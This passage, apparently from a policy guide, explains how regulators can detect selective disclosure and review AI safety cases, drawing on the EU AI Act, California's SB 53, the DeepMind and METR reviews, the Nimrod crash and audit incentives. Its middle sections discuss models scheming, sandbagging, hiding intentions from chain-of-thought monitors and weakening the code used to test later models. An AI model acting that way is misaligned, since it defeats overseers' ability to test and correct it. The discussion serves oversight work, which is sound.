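These figures assume that the runs are independent. Repeating an identical test on an unchanged model tends to give similar results, so hidden runs matter most when the developer varies the prompts, the scoring or the model version until a run passes.

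### Deciding when to stop testing

Even a developer that reports every result can choose when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) analyses this choice using a model based on drug approval. The applicant pays for research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. Everyone sees each result as it arrives, and at every moment the applicant decides whether to continue, apply or give up.

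For example, suppose the developer uses the test above, and the regulator gains 1 from approving a safe model and loses 4 from approving an unsafe one. The regulator should then approve whenever the chance that the model is safe is above 80%. If the model passes its first test, that chance is 82%, and the developer applies at once because another test could only hurt its application. If the model fails, the chance drops to 11%, and the developer needs three passes in a row to get back above 80%. The probability of three passes is about 9%, so the developer gives up if further testing costs more than a 9% chance of approval is worth.

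The regulator therefore tends to see models that only just meet the standard for approval. If testing were free and evidence arrived in very small steps, every safe model in this example would eventually be approved, but so would a quarter of the unsafe ones.

That is the outcome when the regulator can only say yes or no to a single application. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator that can keep asking for more evidence sets a higher bar, but the applicant pays for the extra research and so gives up sooner on products that might have proved good. A regulator that commits to a fixed standard before testing starts does best with a slightly lower bar, which keeps the applicant testing for longer. Both sides prefer this to a regulator that decides as evidence comes in. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that American drug regulation developed roughly this way, with regulators able to request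 more data after 1938 and standards fixed in advance after 1962.

They also find that when research and delay are expensive, society often does better if the applicant faces only the single yes-or-no decision. That may be right for ordinary AI products. Where the hazard is mass deaths, the cost of testing is probably small by comparison, which favours a standard fixed in advance.

A regulator's power to insist on more evidence also depends on the applicant having to choose between testing and abandoning the project. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) notes that if the applicant can pause instead, a range of outcomes becomes possible, whereas without that option the regulator could secure the one it preferred. An AI developer can often pause comfortably because it can use an unreleased model internally while it waits. If developers stop because of cost, the regulator could pay some of it.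 *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes a protocol for subsidised trials in which the developer decides each round whether to continue and reveals every outcome.

### Registering tests and opening the full results

Registration deals with the best-of-five problem. Before testing, the developer records which version of the model it will test, which prompts and tools it will use, how many times it will run the test, how it will score the answers, and what counts as a pass. The regulator can then compare the safety case with the register and ask about anything missing.

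Registration does less to prevent rehearsal, because a developer can try fifty different tests in private and register the three that its model passes. Letting the developer choose the test cases creates a similar problem, which *Persuasion Bias in Science* studied in an experiment. Researchers in the experiment used private information to select samples that would win approval. They behaved as theory predicted, but the evaluators did not, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. An AI regulator can limit both problems by choosing some of the tests itself and keeping the questions secret until the day of the test.

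Access to full results also lets the regulator see failures, abandoned runs and the notes that staff made at the time. Computing records can reveal tests that the developer never mentioned. The drawback is the volume of material, as the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach found. Access also can't provide results from tests that nobody ran, so the regulator still needs a list of tests that every safety case must include.

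### Europe's powers to demand information and run tests

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over developers of general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating Europe-wide risks. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model through an interface or to the source code. Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

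The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Some press reports, such as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), say that the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security. If Mondaq's breakdown is right, these reports exaggerate the safety inquiry, because most of those companies received questions about copyright and training data. The Commission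 has not named the recipients of the safety requests.

In October the Commission was still reviewing replies. The uses of these powers reported so far are all requests under Article 91, which do not imply that a company has broken the law. However, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could use its stronger powers to restrict or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without its own tests, a regulator can ask for an explanation of a surprising result but cannot check that explanation.

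Each request must specify the information required, set a deadline and state the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The threat of fines makes an outright lie risky, but it helps less with things the AI Office doesn't know to ask about. Martino Lena proposes that the office publish a list of the points at which developers make judgement calls, such as when to stop testing, and require them to explain each one. Officials could then ask better questions and compare developers' answers. It would still be hard to tell whether a developer had given its real reasons.

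### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, relies more on publication than on official demands. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main duties. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

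The quarterly summary is valuable because it covers models the public has never seen. But because it is a summary, the developer again decides what goes in. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer writes "the model passed our test" after four hidden failures, the statement is true but arguably misleading, and it is unclear how courts would treat it. A developer that does not mention the test would be harder to catch, because SB 53 does not require developers to list every test they have run.

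In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues advise California on implementing SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published the report in November. (One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, and another to the state office that receives SB 53 reports.) The report describes the act as a way for legislators to avoid two risks, entrenching bad rules by acting too early and leaving the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report says much depends on early choices, such as how detailed the published frameworks must be.

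The act does more for the trust part of this formula than for the verification part. Unlike Article 92, it gives the state no general power to test a model, and Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Governor Newsom's recommendations of 18 November go further, calling for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If enacted, they would give officials something to compare with the developer's own account.

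### Employees who know more than the safety case

An employee may be the only source of information about a test that managers cancelled or a disagreement that nobody wrote down. SB 53 requires developers to set up internal channels for reporting concerns, bars them from retaliating against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and allows those employees to sue. The AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool.

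SB 53 protects only "covered" employees, whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes many people. An engineer on a product team who happens to find a hidden failure may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Contractors may also be excluded, although the offshore workers who feared for their jobs in 1991 were contract workers.

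A regulator cannot decide when a whistleblower comes forward, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. It can depend less on whistleblowers by asking for disagreement as a routine part of the safety case. It could require the developer to submit a written dissent, like the one in OpenAI's procedure, along with the team's response. It could also interview the person who wrote the dissent without managers in the room.

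### Making developers bet on their safety claims

A developer may apply for approval even if it knows its model is unsafe, because approval can be valuable enough to justify paying for a test it will probably fail. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models an applicant that decides whether to take the regulator's test based on the revenue from approval and its chance of getting it. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 100 million and the test described earlier costs 1 million. A developer with an unsafe model still has a 20% chance of passing, so it can expect 20 million in return for the 1 million it spends.

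Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose to change that calculation by making the developer stake money on the result. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. The regulator decides which patterns of test results count as non-compliant.
2. It sets an entry fee and a ceiling on what the developer can earn from the market.
3. It offers a menu of licences. Each licence is a formula that turns test results into permitted revenue, and the menu contains only formulas under which a non-compliant model would, on average, earn no more than the fee.
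4. The developer either pays the fee and picks a licence or stays out of the market.
5. The regulator tests the model, and the formula determines how much the developer may earn.

Suppose the fee to apply for a licence is 25 million, and a model earns 100 million if it passes the regulator's test and nothing if it fails. An unsafe model with a 20% chance of passing would earn 20 million on average, less than the fee, so a developer that knows its model is unsafe won't apply. A safe model with a 90% chance would earn 90 million on average, so its developer will apply. An application is therefore evidence that the developer believes its model is safe, even before the regulator runs any tests. Hidden practice runs don't help the developer mislead anyone, because only the regulator's test counts.

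With a single all-or-nothing bet, a safe model still loses everything 10% of the time. A developer that is unsure about its model would rather spread the risk, so Singh and colleagues also offer licences based on many tests:

permitted revenue = the smaller of R and C × (1 + λ(h₁ − τ)) × (1 + λ(h₂ − τ)) × …

Here C is the fee, R is the ceiling, each h is the score on one test, and τ is the average score that a compliant model must exceed. The developer chooses λ, the size of the bet, and may change it between tests. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, τ is 0.5 and λ is 1, each pass multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each failure halves it. After nine passes and one failure, a stake of 25 million would grow to about 480 million, so the developer would get the ceiling of 100 million. After two passes and eight failures, the developer would have about 0.2 million left.

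The mechanism works only if no mixture of forbidden models counts as permitted. Suppose the rules forbid two particular patterns of results but permit the average of the two. A developer with two bad models could answer half of all queries with each and qualify without improving either. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out every non-compliant developer while attracting every compliant one only if the rules close this gap. (The mathematical condition is that the set of non-compliant distributions of results must be closed and convex.)

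One test of the mechanism used software that sorts photographs of birds into land and water species. One model often relied on the background, so it tended to misclassify water birds pictured on land, and the rules classed it as non-compliant. The other relied less on the background. With a fee of 15 and a ceiling of 250, the better model's licence grew to the ceiling, while the worse model's never recovered the fee. The experiment shows that the mathematics works where test results are plentiful and the regulator knows what it is looking for.

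Frontier models are a much harder case. A few hundred tests can't establish that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below one in ten million, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. The regulator would therefore have to let developers bet on something easier to measure. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a developer could win the bet with an unsafe model.

The ceiling also has to cover everything the developer gains from release. If being first to market brings another 400 million from investors, a 20% chance of passing is worth 100 million, and the 25 million fee no longer deters the developer. Raising the fee would solve that problem but might exclude small companies with safe models. A developer that overestimates its model's safety will also pay the fee and enter. The proposal seems most useful as an addition to ordinary review, for narrow claims that a regulator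 can test many times.

### Signs of selective disclosure

An official without any of these tools can still look for signs that a developer has presented its evidence selectively. Each sign justifies a specific question, though none proves concealment.

- The safety case reports a pass without the number of runs or the versions of the model tested.
- Testing ended immediately after the first good result.
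- A test that appeared in the case for the previous model is missing from this one.
- The developer set the pass mark or scoring rule after seeing the results.
- The results come from a different version of the model, or from one with fewer tools than customers will get.
- The case gives figures for some hazards and only adjectives for others.
- Nobody inside the company seems to have disagreed about anything.
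- An outside tester did not get access before release. Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute no early access to Mythos 5.1, for example, though Martino Lena allows that the company may have acted in good faith.
- The answer to a written question is narrower than the question.

The easiest question to ask is how many times the developer ran each test, including runs with settings and versions that it later dropped. A developer with a good record loses little by answering. Because the regulator knows that the number exists, it can reasonably treat a refusal as a sign of a bad record.

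## Reviewing the argument and its evidence

A developer can disclose every test result and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Once a regulator has the evidence, it has to find out whether the safety case built on it holds together. British regulators have done this for oil platforms and nuclear plants for decades. Their guidance, together with the few outside reviews of AI safety cases so far, suggests working in roughly this order:

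1. Establish what the developer wants permission to do, and whether it wrote the case to support that decision.
2. Find out which harms the case covers, how long it lasts, and what would end it early.
3. Describe the system and its setting, including the model's tools, its memory, and the people who use and monitor it.
4. List the ways the system could cause serious harm, then compare the list with the developer's.
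5. Assume that all the evidence is sound, and ask whether the conclusion follows from it.
6. Check whether the evidence supports the claims that rest on it.
7. Write down the remaining defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if they were true, and ask who has accepted each one and why.

### Before the detailed reading

HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, keep the requirements on safety management and major hazards that Wakeham announced in 1991. They also require an operator to have audit arrangements and to write a self-contained case, which may cite supporting material but must include every essential part of the argument. An AI developer that referred the regulator to a separate 200-page report for its main evidence would not meet this last requirement.

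The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives the timetable that HSE and Britain's offshore environmental regulator follow together. In the first two weeks, a manager reads the case and returns it if it is unlikely to be accepted. Otherwise, specialists read the parts in their field and send the operator formal questions. A separate official then decides, by day 90 for a mobile rig and by day 180 for a production platform. Specialists do not reassess information that the regulator has already accepted. That saves time on platforms, which change slowly, but it would be risky for AI because a claim that was true of one model may not hold for the next.

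Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, advises inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, to work out what a good submission would have to cover before reading most of the one they have received. An inspector who reads passively, starting with the operator's text, tends to follow its reasoning from topic to topic and may never notice a missing topic, and omissions are often the most serious faults. Dallas also tells inspectors not to be shy about rejecting a badly structured case, since the operator has to demonstrate safety and a muddled document does not do that.

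### Six reviewers and a case from Google DeepMind

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind argued that even if the model were misaligned, it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the setting it operates in. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of these requirements.

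*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six outsiders. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers praised the case for setting out its argument unusually clearly. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision about Gemini or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a real decision, which is harsh if it was only research.

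The reviewers had trouble with the basic definitions. The main claim covered every kind of severe harm, but the text discussed only scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm in the case, and elsewhere it had written that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people use.

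It was also unclear which system the claim covered. The reviewers drew up their own description of how a company would use Gemini, with eleven components, including memory, access to tools, monitors, and the people who approve its work. DeepMind had tested only the language model, but the other components can make up for what the model lacks. For example, a model that keeps notes between sessions can gradually learn about its surroundings from them. DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors released within four months but did not specify any measurable change that would invalidate it sooner. Meanwhile, its engineers would be trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on, because a model that plans well and understands its situation is a better product.

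The reviewers then made their own list of hazards. One was that staff could come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understood their own systems well enough to notice problems, even if the model had no bad intentions. Another was that a misaligned model could slip small weaknesses into the code the company uses to test later models. The reviewers thought the model would hardly need stealth, because AI writes more code than people can carefully check. They rated the plausibility of this second hazard as low to moderate but rising.

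DeepMind's argument also relied on the premise that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its support for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

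CrowdStrike is the better counter-example, since Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' definition. Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that overseers would miss someone trying to do damage. But CrowdStrike disproves the premise as DeepMind wrote it. A misaligned model with permission to release updates might only need to make a change that looks like an ordinary mistake.

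The reviewers asked whether each test result would be more likely if the claim it supported were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusion about situational awareness. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. DeepMind had listed several defeaters and stated that the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk the defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

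DeepMind may have filled some of these gaps in work it did not publish. The reviewers saw no formal hazard analysis, no risk targets, and no detailed account of who would use the model or supervise its users. If these documents existed, a regulator could have demanded them. The reviewers add that many of the problems were visible on their first reading, and that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. This is a good argument for a short initial review like the offshore one, because the reviewers spent much of their four person-months filling in things the developer should have supplied.

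### Choosing which claims to check

A regulator can rarely check every claim in a long safety case. Suppose a case rests on 100 supporting claims, five of them are false, and the regulator has time to check 20. If it picks the 20 at random, the chance that it misses all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

If a safety case makes 100 claims, five of them false, and the regulator checks 20 at random, the first false claim has an 80 in 100 chance of falling outside the sample. If it does, the second has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on for all five. Multiplying these chances gives about a 32% chance that the regulator would find nothing wrong. It would have to check 45 claims to bring that below 5%.

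Finding a false claim is also more useful when the conclusion depends on it. Suppose ten of the 100 claims are critical, so that the conclusion fails if any of them is false, while the other 90 only add reassurance. Suppose also that one of the five false claims is critical. A random sample of 20 has a 68% chance of including at least one false claim, but only a 20% chance of including the critical one. If the regulator instead checks all ten critical claims and a random ten of the others, it is certain to examine the critical false claim and has a 38% chance of examining at least one of the other four.

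ONR works in much the same way. Dallas tells inspectors to review the highest-level claims broadly, then sample mostly from areas of high significance, novelty or uncertainty, with a few samples from less significant areas. Those few samples matter because a developer that knows exactly which claims the regulator will check can work on those and neglect the rest. For the same reason, the inspector should normally choose the samples.

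The calculation assumes that the regulator recognises every false claim it checks. If it checks hastily and recognises only half of them, its chance of missing all five false claims with a random sample of 20 rises from 32% to 59%. Checking ten claims carefully leaves about the same chance (58%), so the calculation gives little reason to prefer either approach. ONR nevertheless prefers fewer, deeper checks because faults tend to share causes, so an inspector who follows up one weakness is likely to find others like it. A judgement based on a careful check is also easier to defend later.

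ONR calls its main technique the "deep thin slice". The inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it through every layer of documents to the original data, and where possible to the plant itself. An AI regulator could do this with the claim that a model cannot help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. It would go from the summary to the test report, then to the scoring rules and the transcripts, and finally check whether the developer had tested the version of the model it planned to release. If the scoring in this test was careless, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the scoring in the developer's other tests.

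No method of sampling claims will find a hazard that the developer left out, so the regulator still needs its own list.

### What METR learned with more access

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are similar to safety cases. It had much better access than DeepMind's reviewers. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and could question staff. It agreed that the risk was very low. The number of significant criticisms fell from six in an earlier draft of METR's review to three in the final version, partly because Anthropic had revised its report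 in response.

METR had also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and staff who monitor the reasoning will no longer see them. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of the report.

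Under Dallas's rule for such assurances, an inspector may accept one on a minor matter, for instance from someone with first-hand knowledge, and should record who gave it. On a central matter, the inspector must insist on evidence. METR could not always follow this rule. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models. It had permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published.

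The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the tests as artificial and thought it might behave differently in them. METR would also have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

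Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research, because the model could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion without outside evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months in public use.

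The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months. The lowest answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers would be consistent with a chance of 1% or 49%. Five employees at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

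Anthropic agreed to correct this, so METR published two versions of its review, one covering the report as originally submitted and one covering the corrected report. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original report. Similarly, when ONR rates a safety case, it gives no credit for improvements that its own inspectors prompted. This seems right, because reviewers will sometimes miss mistakes that a developer relies on them to find.

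A regulator also can't count on seeing an unfavourable review of this kind. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, although METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future. Some reports get no outside review at all. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request one for the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

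### What a favourable review establishes

METR's verdict in May separates the question of whether a model is safe from the question of whether its safety case shows that it is. Acceptance should depend on the second. A regulator deciding before release would have had only Anthropic's report, without evidence from months of public use, and should have sent the case back. Returning a case is worthwhile even when its conclusion is probably true, because developers tend to reuse their methods. A survey that cannot distinguish 1% from 49% will be no better at detecting the first model that can replace a researcher.

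A favourable review shows that competent people examined the most important claims, using the material they had, and found no fault that would defeat the argument. It does not show that the developer disclosed every bad test result, that the model is safe in other uses, or that the monitoring described in the case is actually running. Inspectors can partly check the monitoring by visiting. Dallas notes that the paperwork sometimes describes a state that the plant has never fully reached.

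Careful reviewers can also be wrong. ONR expects its inspectors to be able to show that they did what a reasonable person with their qualifications would have done. It insists on thorough records so that they can still show this if an accident happens long after the review.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known example of several organisations approving a badly wrong safety case comes from the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister asked by the British government to investigate, concluded in his 2009 review that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe. The design flaws that made this possible were decades old.

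The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave regarded it as the best opportunity to find the flaws, and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its work as complete without making clear to its customer that it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

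The Ministry of Defence's project team and QinetiQ, the company it had engaged as an independent adviser, both signed off the work without reading it properly. The case's author, customer and independent reviewer had therefore all failed. A reviewer who had counted the open hazards would have known that the work was unfinished. An inspector who had examined in depth only the part of the case covering the bay where the fire probably started might have gone on to check the aircraft itself, where fuel could reach a hot pipe.

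The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" resembles METR's use of Opus 4.6's public record, but METR's reasoning is stronger. Its argument in May was about what the model could do, and if Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, some of its many users would probably have noticed within months. A record without accidents is much weaker evidence that rare accidents won't happen. The Nimrod had such a record for decades, even though its flaws were already in place.

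### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases encourage failures like this. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, tend to stop when they have enough, and give less weight to evidence against their view, a pattern psychologists call confirmation bias. She proposed that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, since that is how they find hazards.

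Anthropic's survey shows how such a bias could arise without dishonesty. The company followed up with the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk, but apparently not with those whose answers were reassuring, so any misunderstanding behind a reassuring answer would have gone unnoticed. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

As part of his remedy, Haddon-Cave proposed calling the documents "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this. They blame poor risk management during development for what they call "paper safety", in which a case merely rubber-stamps decisions already made. A developer that starts identifying hazards before it trains a model can still change the training, while one that starts writing the case just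 before release can do little except defend what it has built. Starting early answers part of Leveson's objection, but the developer still writes the case and wants to release the model.

A more direct reply is to have someone else write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. Barrett and colleagues deliberately adopted Leveson's attitude and wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument. In the first, they argued that tests on particular tasks cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent. In the second, they disputed the comparison with human employees, because AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In the third, they argued that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, which aviation and nuclear regulators already require.

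People who write counter-cases to find faults will always find some. The first counter-case would count against almost any frontier model today, and a regulator that treated every such argument as decisive would never accept anything. METR deals with this by grading its criticisms. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one makes some claim less certain, and a critical one is likely to change the conclusion. It found no critical issues in either 2026 review, but in May it admitted that it would have graded some as critical without the outside evidence. A regulator without such evidence should grade more strictly.

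Independent review is the other common response, and QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows its limits. An independent reviewer can share the author's assumptions, or sign without reading. A regulator should therefore ask reviewers which claims they checked, how far they followed each one, and what evidence would have reversed their conclusion. It should also record disagreements among its own staff. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator has a formal procedure for differences of professional judgement, and its specialists must record any finely balanced decision. Officials can then see which claims nearly failed before accepting a case.

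## Choosing and paying outside assessors

An official who can't check every claim in a safety case will want an outside assessor to check some of them. Whoever hires the assessor can influence what it finds, so the official has to answer four questions when designing the arrangement:

- Who selects the assessor? The developer, the regulator or an insurer could do it, and the regulator could choose by lot.
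- Who pays? The developer can pay the assessor directly, or pay a levy into a fund from which the regulator pays.
- Who checks the assessor? Someone can repeat a sample of its tests, or the regulator can wait for complaints.
- Who bears the cost of its mistakes? A careless assessor might owe damages, lose its licence or lose nothing.

In most AI schemes so far, the developer both selects and pays the assessor. This developer-pays arrangement is called issuer-pays in the credit rating industry.

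### How honest assessors become lenient

When developers pay their assessors, the obvious danger is that an assessor will sell a favourable report, but assessments can also become more lenient when every assessor is honest. Suppose 100 companies use two honest assessors, with 50 clients each. The strict one fails 30% of its clients each year, while the other interprets the same standard more generously and fails 10%. Clients that fail move to the other assessor. The strict assessor has 40 clients after one year and 34 after two. In the long run it has 25, and the overall failure rate falls from 20% to 15%, although neither assessor has changed how it judges.

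The strict assessor's managers will notice that they are losing clients. Suppose a client is worth 1 million a year in profit and usually stays for ten years. If a harsh report makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, its expected cost to the assessor is 3 million. If a lenient report carries a 2% chance of losing a licence worth 20 million, its expected cost is only 0.4 million, so leniency is more profitable. A regulator that re-checked one report in five, recognised every lenient one and withdrew the licence each time would raise the expected cost of leniency to 4 million, more than that of a harsh report. Alternatively, the regulator could assign clients to assessors, so that a harsh report would no longer cost the assessor anything.

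Friendship can also make assessors lenient. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. But he also says auditors need access to people more than to documents. Keeping assessors at a distance would protect their independence, but they would learn less.

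### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who selects and pays assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

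Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had apparently not taken all the measurements they reported.

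The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it found.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
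4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table shows the results for suspended particles, a major air pollutant.

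| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported implausibly many readings just below the limit, perhaps because such readings attract less attention than very clean ones. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though the last row of the table suggests that some continued.

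Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. The auditors in Gujarat became much more truthful when their incentives changed, so close involvement with clients can't have been the whole problem, although Duflo and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that it makes impartiality psychologically impossible.

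Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Their owners had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. An AI regulator that gets accurate reports but never acts on them should not expect developers to respond in the same way.

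Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Plants could undermine a higher fee with side payments if nobody re-checked the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part may therefore not get the same result.

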